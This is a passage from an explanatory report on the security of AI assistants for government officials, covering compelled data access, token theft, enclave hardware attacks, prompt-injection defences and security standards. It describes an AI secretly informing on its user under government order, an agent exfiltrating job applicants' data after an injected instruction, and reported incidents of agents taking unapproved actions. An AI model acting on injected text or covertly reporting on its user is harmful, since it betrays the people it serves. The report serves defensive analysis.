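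British law has no equivalent ban. The home secretary must consider the security of the systems affected but can decide that the benefits outweigh the risk. In the first few years of Australia's law, police reported dozens of voluntary requests and no orders to build a new ability. Those figures leave out ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, which reports its use of the law separately and in secret.

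### How much secrecy hides

The lack of known orders to AI companies is weak evidence that none exist. A company that receives a British notice can't reveal it without the home secretary's permission, and Australia can imprison people for up to five years for unauthorised disclosure. In the United States, surveillance directives are secret and courts often seal wiretap disputes. Reuters reported in 2018 that a judge had refused to hold Facebook in contempt for failing to tap encrypted voice calls, but the court's reasoning remains secret.

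Britain maintained its secrecy about the Apple notice even after newspapers around the world had covered it. In February 2026, the UK's information regulator, the ICO, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it held information about the notice. Two US legislators told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. Keenan and Basri say no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

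Large changes tend to leak. The Apple order became public within weeks, and Reuters learned of Yahoo's program from former employees. Reuters reported that Yahoo's own security team found the program and at first thought hackers had installed it. An order affecting every ChatGPT user would probably become public eventually for similar reasons, but adding instructions to one foreign official's account might involve only a few employees and give her nothing unusual to notice.

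Jeong and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no real case of an agent secretly informing on its user had surfaced, but they were studying the technology and didn't look for government orders. Providers could publish the instructions their assistants receive, but users would also need a way to check that the servers were using those instructions.

### The case for and against

The British government argues that a judge can already authorise access to a criminal's home, parcels or car, and that online services should be no different. A spokesperson quoted by Martin said such decisions shouldn't be made "in the boardrooms of technology companies". This argument is reasonable for terrorists and child abusers, some of whom will plan crimes with an assistant and delete the evidence. An order for one suspect's new chats could also intrude less than a warrant for years of old ones.

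Governments that can't order a provider to help can still spy on its users by other means. The FBI got into the San Bernardino shooter's phone by paying for a hacking method that it didn't share with Apple, so the flaw stayed open on other people's phones. Letting governments seek such orders from a judge in an open legal process might be safer than leaving them to buy secret flaws.

Opponents reply that other people can misuse any surveillance system a company builds. In 2004 and 2005, intruders activated dormant wiretapping software in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, US officials said Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies and copied some information that police had requested under court orders. An AI company's system for secretly copying chats would attract similar intruders, who could use it on people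 no judge had approved as targets.

The Home Office replies that it never has direct access to a company's systems and that strict safeguards apply. Those safeguards limit what officials do, but they don't bind intruders like those in the Vodafone case. Liberty (2026) also warns that a "backdoor" could expose people's health records, bank details and private conversations. Once a provider has built one for the British government, it will find it harder to tell the Chinese or Indian government that building one is impossible.

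The comparison with a house or a parcel fits copying chats better than giving the assistant extra instructions, since a live copy is close to an ordinary wiretap. An assistant given extra instructions would be more like a secretary ordered by police to search her employer's files and report on them. Democracies let police ask a secretary to inform, but they don't generally force her to do it in secret for months. The assistant might also misjudge what it found and send officials a confident report about a concession the user never meant to offer.

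A criminal suspect may eventually see the evidence in court and challenge how the police got it. The trade official would probably never learn of the order, so only the provider could object.

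## Which technical designs reduce what can be taken?

If a provider doesn't have the trade official's chats, neither a government order nor a break-in can get them from it. Several designs aim for this by deleting data sooner, keeping it on her own computer, or processing it in hardware that the provider's staff can't inspect. None of them stops a malicious email from steering the assistant. Preventing that takes separate defences, and the strongest make the assistant noticeably less useful.

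### Holding less data

Suppose the official has ten conversations a day with her assistant, 250 days a year. After three years, a provider that keeps everything until she deletes it will hold 7,500 of them. A provider that deletes each one after 30 days will hold about 200, so a hacker or an agency with a court order would get her recent work but not three years of it.

Short retention doesn't protect a user from someone who copies her chats as she writes them, or from an order to stop deleting them, such as the one OpenAI received in the New York Times's lawsuit. Some customers also can't get a retention period shorter than 30 days, because Anthropic keeps everything sent to its strongest models for that long.

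Turning off an assistant's memory removes the ready-made profile of the user and stops an attacker from planting a false fact that outlasts the conversation. But an official would then have to explain more each time, so she might prefer to keep a separate memory for each negotiation and delete it when the talks end.

Narrower permissions give only limited protection against spying. Google lets an app ask for read-only access to Gmail, which is enough for an assistant that only writes briefings. This stops an intruder from writing to colleagues in the official's name, but a spy mostly wants to read the mail. Google offers no Gmail permission limited to one folder or one correspondent. Google Drive does better, because an app can ask for access to only the files that the user picks.

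A token thief would want the long-lived token that OpenAI stores. A provider could make that token expire every evening, though users would then have to sign in again each morning. It could also tie the token to a secret key in its own hardware, so that a copy wouldn't work anywhere else. Neither measure would have stopped Storm-0558, which forged its own tokens, and neither would stop an intruder who signs in to an official's ChatGPT account and asks questions.

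### Running the model on the user's device

An assistant that runs entirely on an official's laptop has no provider for a government to approach, but the laptop's memory limits the size of the model. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 1.5 gigabytes and fits on a phone. A model with 70 billion takes up about 35 gigabytes, more memory than most laptops have.

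Apple's on-device model had about 3 billion parameters in 2025. Apple recommended it for jobs such as summarising text and picking out names and dates, and said it wasn't meant as a general-knowledge chatbot. It can shorten a long email, but preparing a briefing is harder because the assistant has to decide what to search for, read a dozen documents and notice what has changed since the last meeting.

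According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, some of its newest models run on the device, but the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, go to the cloud. Apple has long sold its products partly on keeping data on the device, so this is fairly good evidence that phone-sized models can't yet do everything people want from an assistant.

Benchmark results also suggest that small models struggle with assistant work. AgentDojo tests assistants on 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 completed 88.7% of the tasks when there were no attacks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small cloud model from 2025, completed 22.7%. Newer small models are probably better.

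A ministry could also run a larger open model on its own servers. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4 Flash completed 89.5% of the tasks across three of AgentDojo's four groups. The ministry would lose little ability, but it would have to guard the servers itself.

### What malware takes from a local assistant

OpenClaw keeps its settings, keys and memory in ordinary files on the user's computer. In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data-stealing malware, reported that such malware had taken these files from a real user (Infosecurity Magazine, *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life*). The stolen data included the user's email address, a token for controlling the agent, cryptographic keys and the agent's memory files. Hudson Rock thought the memory files probably contained daily logs of the user's activities, private messages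 and calendar events.

The token could be as useful to a thief as the files. A thief could use it to connect to the victim's OpenClaw remotely if the installation was reachable from the internet (The Hacker News, 2026).

Techzine's *Infostealer steals identity of AI agent OpenClaw* describes malware that searched broadly for sensitive file types and folders and happened to pick up the agent's files, though it wasn't written to target OpenClaw. Hudson Rock expected criminals to start building tools for that purpose, and they soon did so for a related product, AI coding assistants. Coker (2026) reports in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* that Symantec found new versions of the Aoki malware that steal keys and tokens from these assistants, including Claude and Gemini. Criminals have also published OpenClaw add-ons that carry malware, including two that steal data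 from Macs, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*.

EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) describes a Google report from November on attacks against cryptocurrency firms. The suspected state group altered the settings of developers' tools to install a backdoor. The AI tool gave the hackers a way into the developers' computers, and there is no sign that they were after the tool's memory.

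If a spy already controls the official's laptop, a local assistant adds mainly a summary and a record of the official's questions. The bigger change is that the official would rely on whatever protects one laptop, which she carries through airports, instead of a large company's security team.

### How Apple's Private Cloud Compute works

Confidential computing lets a large cloud model process data inside protected hardware, which is meant to keep even the server's operator from reading it. Apple built Private Cloud Compute on this idea in 2024, for requests that are too hard for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the steps:

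1. The user's device prepares a request without her name or account. It attaches a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate but not who sent it.
2. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides her internet address. Apple's system then offers a small group of servers without knowing whom it is choosing them for.
3. Each server presents a certificate and a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it is running. This proof is called attestation. The device compares the fingerprint with a public log and refuses to send anything if it doesn't match.
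4. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can open it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logs, and it changes its disk encryption keys at every restart.

Apple also promises to publish the software so that outside researchers can look for ways it might leak data. The security firm Trail of Bits (*PCC*, 2024) judged the design far better than many others. It pointed out that Apple could keep its promise to retain nothing only if it didn't train models on users' requests.

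A government that ordered Apple to produce the official's old requests would get nothing, because Apple doesn't have them. An order to start copying her new ones would be hard to carry out secretly. Apple would need to put altered software on the servers, and her phone would reject it unless its fingerprint appeared in the public log. Researchers would see the new log entry, though Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the corresponding software. The phone is probably the weaker point, since Apple also writes the software that checks the servers.

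A design in which servers keep no user data suits single requests better than an assistant with a long memory. The memory has to stay on the user's device or in storage that only she can unlock. A task that runs overnight would need her device to start it.

Google and Meta have built similar systems. Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta particularly needed such a system because WhatsApp chats are end-to-end encrypted. Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. In both systems, the device checks the server before sending data, and a relay hides the user's IP address.

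Apple's, Google's and Meta's systems differ mainly in their hardware. Apple's original servers use its own chips throughout. Google and Meta both rely on AMD's protection for general processing, but Google runs the models on its own AI chips and Meta runs them on Nvidia's. For outside checks, Meta has Cloudflare keep the log of software fingerprints, while Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its design.

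### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this protection cheaply. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot recorded the encrypted data passing through. The researchers built the equipment mostly from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for a comparable setup.

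The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address in the same way. The researchers couldn't read the encrypted text directly, but they could recognise repeats and build a kind of dictionary. They watched an Intel server produce one attestation and worked out the secret key used to sign it. They could then sign false attestations for any computer, including one with no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different machine as their own. A phone that relied on these attestations alone would have sent its data to a server that anyone could read.

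Secure enclaves are meant to protect data while a server processes it, but an attacker with physical access to the server can defeat some of them. Battering RAM, an attack developed at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that costs less than €50 to reach protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The researchers say it leaves no trace. Another attack, TEE.fail, also requires control of the server's operating system and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

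Neither problem has a software fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to the repetitive encryption, which only new processor hardware can change. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans to address TEE.fail, because AMD never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position.

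That is a reasonable position if the threat is a criminal on the internet, who can't walk into a guarded data centre, but it is much less reassuring against a state. An intelligence service can recruit a maintenance worker, tamper with servers in transit or pressure the company that owns the data centre. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways in. Confidential computing is also supposed to protect users from the server's operator, the one party that always has physical access.

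Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) shows how to extract a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so an attacker who extracts it could forge attestations for that chip. Milan dates from 2021, and a provider can avoid it by using newer processors.

Apple's system is now more exposed to this kind of attack than it was. In 2026 Apple began running some of its requests on Google Cloud servers protected by Intel and Nvidia technologies that the TEE.fail team had already defeated. Apple says it doesn't rely on those technologies alone. It keeps a tamper-evident record of every Google machine in the system and, for parts that could leak data, requires proof from at least two independent vendors, so a forged Intel attestation should not be enough. Apple planned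 to phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview.

A spy inside the data center might still be able to read the memory of a genuine server, but couldn't easily choose whose data arrived there. Suppose the service had 10,000 servers, the spy controlled one, and a negotiator sent 20 requests a day. If the system assigned requests to servers at random, the spy would see one of the negotiator's requests about every 500 days. Attacking her phone would be a better way to get her notes.

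### Teaching a model to ignore strangers

Confidential computing does not protect against prompt injection, because the model inside the protected server still reads malicious emails. Providers train their models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and this now works well against human attackers. In a public contest, their injections have succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

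In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models resisted prompt injection by AI agents. They set 16 agents to work on each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes, saw how close each attempt had come, and could try up to 320 versions of the injected text. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, withstanding the attacks in 66 scenarios. Three older Gemini models withstood them in between one and ten. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, each withstood them in one.

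The test conditions favoured the attacker in some ways. The Google DeepMind researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models. The injected text requested harmless actions, such as logging someone's pulse, which a model has less reason to refuse than handing over passwords. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios.

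Someone would notice if a spy sent the official 320 emails. The spy could instead open an account with the same assistant, fill it with invented mail, practise there and send her only the version that worked.

The open models were among the easiest to trick. A ministry that runs one on its own servers to escape foreign court orders would therefore need stronger defences around it than a customer of Google might.

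### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. Suppose the official writes, "Summarise the delegation's emails and send the summary to my deputy."

- A planning model sees her request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the emails, summarise them, send the result to the deputy.
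- A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send or search for anything.
- Ordinary software runs the program. It labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed successor, explains. Before each action, it checks those labels against a set of rules.

An instruction hidden in an email can reach the second model and distort the summary, but it can't add a step to the plan. If an email gives a false new address for the deputy, the label marks the address as coming from an outsider, so the software can block its use. This would work against planted memories only if the label stayed attached when the assistant saved the address.

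*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the CaMeL design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap when several agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, work together. In their test, an attacker had hidden an instruction in a database containing job applicants' details. One agent fetched the details, and a second passed them to a third in a message that included the hidden instruction. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers closed the gap by making agents pass instructions and data separately.

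Without CaMeL, attacks on a version of AgentDojo succeeded 12.9% of the time, averaged over five models. The rate fell to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with a corrected version of CaMeL. The test used a fixed set of attacks, though, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no added defence.

### What the defences cost

Ma and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison, in which an AI model rewrote each attack over six rounds and was told only how often its attempts had worked. The table gives their results for an assistant built on GPT-4o-mini, an older model that is easy to trick and so shows the differences clearly.

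| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed when not under attack | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Removes text that looks like an injected instruction | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Uses a model to clean retrieved text | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits which tools the assistant may use for a request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
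| ROPE | Requires sensitive details, such as a recipient, to come from the user | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance and labels data | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

The defence PIGuard looked perfect against fixed attacks, but failed when the attacker adapted. In one example, the fixed attack hid a message to the "AI assistant" in a bill, and PIGuard removed it. The adaptive attack rewrote the bill as an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account number. PIGuard found nothing to remove, and the assistant paid. In 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues had already attacked twelve such defences with full knowledge of them, raising the success rate against most from near zero to over 90%.

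With CaMeL, attacks succeeded no more than 1.8% of the time on any of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. But CaMeL also made each assistant much less useful. DeepSeek V4 Flash's task completion rate fell from 89.5% to 38.6%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 77.2% to 52.6%. These results are far worse than the "comparable task performance" that *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) attributes to CaMeL.

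CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. On a separate set of industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran it without any rules about where data could go. A ministry would want those rules, which would probably block some legitimate work too.

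ROPE and Progent seem to offer a better trade-off. Ma and several colleagues also designed ROPE, so other researchers should repeat the comparison. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a second, preliminary test of Progent, found that attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before they were adapted and 2.6% after.

On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, both models tested completed fewer than 7% of the tasks with Progent. CaMeL completed none in an earlier study, because it needs someone to write detailed rules for each new setting. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini completed 43.3%, compared with 46.7% with no defence.

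The wording of the user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had spelled out what to do, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the action to the retrieved text, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The second figure is based on only 24 cases. The official would be safer asking her assistant to summarize the delegation's email than to deal with it, but people want assistants largely so that they can delegate tasks without spelling them out.

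### Blocking the way out

A provider can also accept that some prompt injections will work and try to stop the data from leaving. OpenAI offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for people who face advanced threats. It disables some features and limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network.

The Copilot attacks all ended with a request to an address the attacker controlled. Lockdown Mode blocks the main ways of making such a request from ChatGPT by switching features off, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that a prompt injection can still make an answer wrong.

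The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* quotes OpenAI's warning that, even with Lockdown Mode on, risk "may remain through enabled Apps". If an official has connected Gmail with permission to send, the assistant could still email a document to the wrong person. To prevent this, she would need to combine Lockdown Mode with read-only access, leaving her with an assistant that can brief her but can't browse the live web or reply to anyone.

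### The designs against the four routes

| Design | Compel the provider | Break in | Trick the assistant | Buy the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention, no memory | Protects old chats, not new ones | Leaves less to steal from the provider | Prevents lasting false memories only | Leaves less old data to sell |
| Read-only, short-lived tokens | Little effect on stored chats | Limits how long a stolen token works and what it can do | Stops the assistant from sending mail | Gives connected apps less data |
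| Model on the user's device | Leaves no provider with a copy, but police can seize the device | Makes the device the target | No effect by itself | Few outside companies receive anything |
| Confidential computing | Leaves little to hand over unless someone alters the software or hardware | Much harder, but physical attacks remain | No effect | Leaves the provider nothing readable to sell |
| CaMeL and similar designs | No effect | No effect | Stops nearly all tested attacks, at a high cost in usefulness | No effect |
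| Lockdown Mode | No effect | Little effect | Blocks most exits, but not connected apps | Sends less to outside websites |

The protection these designs offer is hardest to judge when a state buys the data, because data often leaks before it reaches any of these systems. The VPN browser extension that copied people's chats took them from the browser, where they have to be readable, so confidential servers and short retention wouldn't have helped its users. A ministry can address this risk more cheaply by controlling which extensions its staff install.

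For the official, the easiest useful combination is 30-day retention, no memory and read-only access, all of which a ministry can arrange with existing products or settings. She would still be exposed to a live tap and to a well-made malicious email. She could reduce both risks by keeping her negotiating limits in files the assistant can't open and not discussing them with it.

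## What do security standards and government rules require of a deployment?

When a government ministry deploys a personal AI assistant, most of the binding security rules cover the underlying cloud service. The documents written specifically for AI agents are advice, voluntary standards or drafts. They address stolen tokens and malicious emails fairly well, but they barely address a foreign government ordering the provider to hand over data.

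### Advice from the security agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA and five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), recommends never giving an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data and using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

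Read literally, this rules out using an agent to prepare the trade official for tariff talks. Some of the risks the agencies describe also apply to an assistant that only answers questions, although her ministry could fairly argue that such an assistant isn't an agent, because the agencies are mainly concerned with systems that act without constant human supervision. They warn that these systems are attractive targets because they gather users' prompts, an organisation's documents and its access keys in one place. An assistant that has read her mailbox is attractive for the same reason, even if it can't send email.

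The agencies give two examples of excessive permissions that a personal assistant could easily have: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also want credentials to expire when a job is finished. OpenAI's connectors only partly meet this expectation, because OpenAI also stores a long-lived token.

The agencies recommend defending against malicious emails with filters, which they expect to help only partially, and with human approval for risky actions. They say the people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Claude's Auto mode fits poorly with this advice because an automated check makes that decision.

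*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* takes a stricter view, arguing that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. David C, who wrote it, is a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that co-wrote the May advice. The post recommends a rule that Simon Willison and another programmer worked out online: while a model is reading someone's text, it should have no more power than that person.

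Under this rule, an assistant reading the foreign delegation's email shouldn't be able to search the official's mailbox, because she wouldn't let the delegation search it. That would forbid even an ordinary briefing, in which the assistant reads her notes and the delegation's messages together. Most ministries will probably find the rule too strict to follow completely, but they can still apply it to the most dangerous abilities, such as sending mail and opening web pages.

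The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency told organisations to give each agent its own identity, block network connections by default where possible, and make sure they can stop an agent immediately. The NCSC also told them to count an agent's OAuth permissions when estimating how much damage it could do. The NCSC is preparing formal guidance to replace this advice.

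### Logs that help defenders and spies

The agencies want detailed logs of what an agent does, including users' prompts, the model's reasoning and its use of memory. David C suggests that organisations may need to record all of the model's inputs and outputs. These logs would help investigators, as the State Department's mail log did with Storm-0558. David C adds that an attacker usually needs several attempts, so a series of failed actions might reveal an attack before it succeeds.

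But a complete log of the official's conversations is another copy that an agency could demand with a court order or a hacker could steal. The agencies recommend preventing agents from altering logs, which protects the evidence but doesn't make it more private. The ministry could reduce the risk by keeping the full log itself, on a system the provider can't read, and deleting it after a few months, although some attacks would be discovered only after the log is gone.

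The joint advice doesn't mention governments compelling a provider to hand over data. This isn't very surprising, since five of the six agencies are signals intelligence services or parts of one, including the NSA, which collects data under Section 702. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the NCSC has separately advised organisations that use hosted models to find vulnerabilities to consider where the models are and which countries' laws apply to them. A ministry should consider the same questions about an assistant that reads its mail.

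### The European standard

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. Countries had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. The standard is voluntary, but a ministry can make it a condition of a contract. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

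Several of the requirements bear directly on an assistant:

- The AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and someone must assess the risk of each.
- The organisation running the system must log what the system and its users do.
- That organisation must tell users how and where it will use, access and store their data, including whether employees or partners will review it.
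- If the developer can't fix a security threat, users must hear about it. The official's ministry would therefore have to warn her about prompt injection.

ETSI also requires developers to build systems that withstand attacks and unexpected inputs. If David C is right, no assistant that reads outside email can fully meet that requirement, and ETSI accepts that some risk will remain. The requirement to clean up inputs applies when "designing the model", so it is unclear how far it covers emails that arrive once the assistant is in use.

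ETSI recommends that developers log changes to the standing instructions they give a model, and says they can share the log with customers. If a government secretly ordered a provider to add instructions, the provider would presumably leave that change out of the customers' copy. But a provider that regularly publishes these changes would have to falsify a record to hide one, which is harder to ask of its staff than saying nothing.

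The standard has no specific rules for OAuth tokens or an assistant's memory. It requires the ministry to tell the official that her data is in Frankfurt, for example, but not that a US court can order the provider to hand it over.

### What NIST has drafted

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the security guidance that federal agencies follow. Its work on AI agents is still at an early stage.

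*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft published in February, mostly asks questions. One is how an organisation should judge the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined it, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. This matters for a ministry because an official may have permission to read every document about the tariff talks, but a one-page summary of them all is more sensitive than any one document. The draft also asks how to limit an agent's permissions when nobody can predict everything it will need to do.

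The project would cover workplace agents, including ones that manage calendars, and leave agents used by private individuals for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses.

NIST is also planning "overlays", each a set of controls selected from its security catalogue for a particular kind of system. They would cover, for example, a workplace copilot that creates calendar entries, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a project page updated on 20 October 2026, lists one overlay for assistants and two for agents, all still proposals. The only draft available is an outline for predictive AI. The project's name comes from a September executive order that told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead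 of "Artificial Intelligence".

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is NIST's most useful draft for an assistant's connectors, though it isn't mainly about AI. It gives recommendations to federal agencies and cloud companies, and NIST took comments on it until January 2026. KPMG suggests that organisations review how their systems validate tokens and which services each token is meant for before the final version comes out. Storm-0558 got in because Microsoft's business mail service failed to check tokens in this way. KPMG expects NIST to follow the draft with guidance on tokens for AI agents.

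### Certificates for the cloud underneath

US agencies generally need cloud services to be approved under FedRAMP, a government programme that assesses them at Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much harm a breach would do. Its requirements come from the same NIST catalogue as the planned overlays and cover passwords, encryption, logging and much else, but they weren't written for models that might follow instructions in a stranger's email. Google's Gemini assistant for Workspace received High approval in March 2025. This is good evidence that Google guards its servers well, but much weaker evidence about whether an outsider can trick the assistant.

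The Defense Department adds its own "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 are for unclassified information that still needs protection, and level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Data at these levels normally has to stay in the United States or on the department's own premises. But ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had engineers in China helping to maintain the department's cloud, supervised by Americans who often lacked the skills to spot sabotage. Microsoft stopped the practice within days, and the department later banned it.

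FedRAMP's High level keeps data under US jurisdiction. This protects an American agency from foreign court orders, but an EU ministry that chose a service for its High rating would put its data well within reach of American courts.

Europe has no EU-wide equivalent. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been drafting a cloud certificate called EUCS since 2020. France wanted the top level to require protection from foreign law, as its own SecNumCloud scheme does, but a 2024 draft dropped the idea. The EU still hadn't adopted EUCS when the European Commission proposed new certification rules in January 2026.

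Germany's C5 scheme deals with government requests more directly than any of the documents on AI agents. Its 2020 edition requires cloud providers to disclose which jurisdictions apply to them, have each official request for data legally reviewed, and tell the affected customer unless the law forbids it. Under that exception, a provider could still comply with a secret US FISA directive without telling the customer.

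| Document | Status | Tokens | Logs | Outside text | Memory | Foreign legal access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint advice on agents (Australian Signals Directorate) | Advice | Expire when the job ends | Prompts, reasoning and actions | Filters and human approval | Monitor its use | Nothing |
| NCSC post on prompt injection (David C) | Advice | Nothing specific | Possibly everything the model reads and writes | No powerful tools while reading it | Nothing | Nothing |
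| EN 304 223 (ETSI) | Adopted, voluntary | General access rules | System and user actions | Checks on inputs | Nothing specific | Users learn where data is, not who can demand it |
| Agent identity paper (Booth and colleagues) | Draft | Asks how to issue and revoke keys | Asks how to make them tamper-proof | Asks which controls work | Nothing | Nothing |
| FedRAMP High | Binding on US agencies | General credential rules | Detailed | General input checks | Same rules as other stored data | Keeps data under US jurisdiction |
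| C5 (2020) | Audit scheme that customers can require | General credential rules | Detailed | No rules on prompt injection | Same rules as other stored data | Legal review, and notice where lawful |

### What governments allow on their own staff's computers

Governments have tended to ban assistants first and approve particular versions later. In March 2024, the US House of Representatives banned its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot because its cybersecurity office thought the product might leak House data to cloud services the House hadn't approved. The ban covered the commercial version, and officials said they would evaluate a government version that Microsoft was building. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would start giving Copilot to staff, with stronger legal and data protections.

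The New York Times reported in March 2026 that the office that runs the Senate's technology had cleared ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work.

In December 2025 the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial models, starting with Gemini, for unclassified information up to level 5. Google began offering agents there in March 2026. Two months later the NSA, part of the same department, co-wrote the advice to keep agents away from sensitive tasks. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because much of the information at level 5 is sensitive by definition. The department seems to have decided that using an approved cloud service offsets some of the risk the NSA describes.

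Governments have treated DeepSeek much more strictly, mainly because Chinese law could compel it to share data. Australia, Taiwan, and several South Korean ministries and US states banned it from government devices in early 2025, and the Czech Republic followed in July. In December 2025, Congress told the Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The law covers AI that DeepSeek developed, so it appears to include models the department could run on its own servers without sending DeepSeek any data. Concern about data reaching China wouldn't by itself justify such a broad ban, but open models were also among the easiest to trick in Google DeepMind's tests.

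China also restricts assistants. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had warned government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, against installing OpenClaw on office computers. Some employees who had already installed it had to tell their superiors so that someone could check the machine and possibly remove the software. Meanwhile, some Chinese cities were offering subsidies to companies that built products with OpenClaw. Users can run OpenClaw with a Chinese model, so the restrictions can't be meant only to keep data from American companies. Chinese officials seem to share the worry that an agent with wide access to a computer is dangerous wherever its provider is based.

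### When the provider can change the model

Most of these rules are about who can get the data, but a US court case raised concerns about the provider's control over how the model behaves. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company asked for limits on military use of Claude. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

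In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's argument was about what Anthropic could do, and it would apply to any company that updates its model remotely. The trade official's ministry could make the same argument about every American provider, and the US government could make it about every European one. A ministry can limit this risk but can't remove it by contract. ETSI requires organisations to tell users before updating a model, and recommends that developers offer fixed versions that customers can test first. A ministry that runs an open model on its own servers decides when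 to change it.

### What the trade official should connect

If the official's ministry decides to give her an assistant, its most important choice is the provider, and none of the documents on agents helps much with that. For talks with the United States, the ministry would want a service outside US jurisdiction, such as one with SecNumCloud certification, or a model on its own servers.

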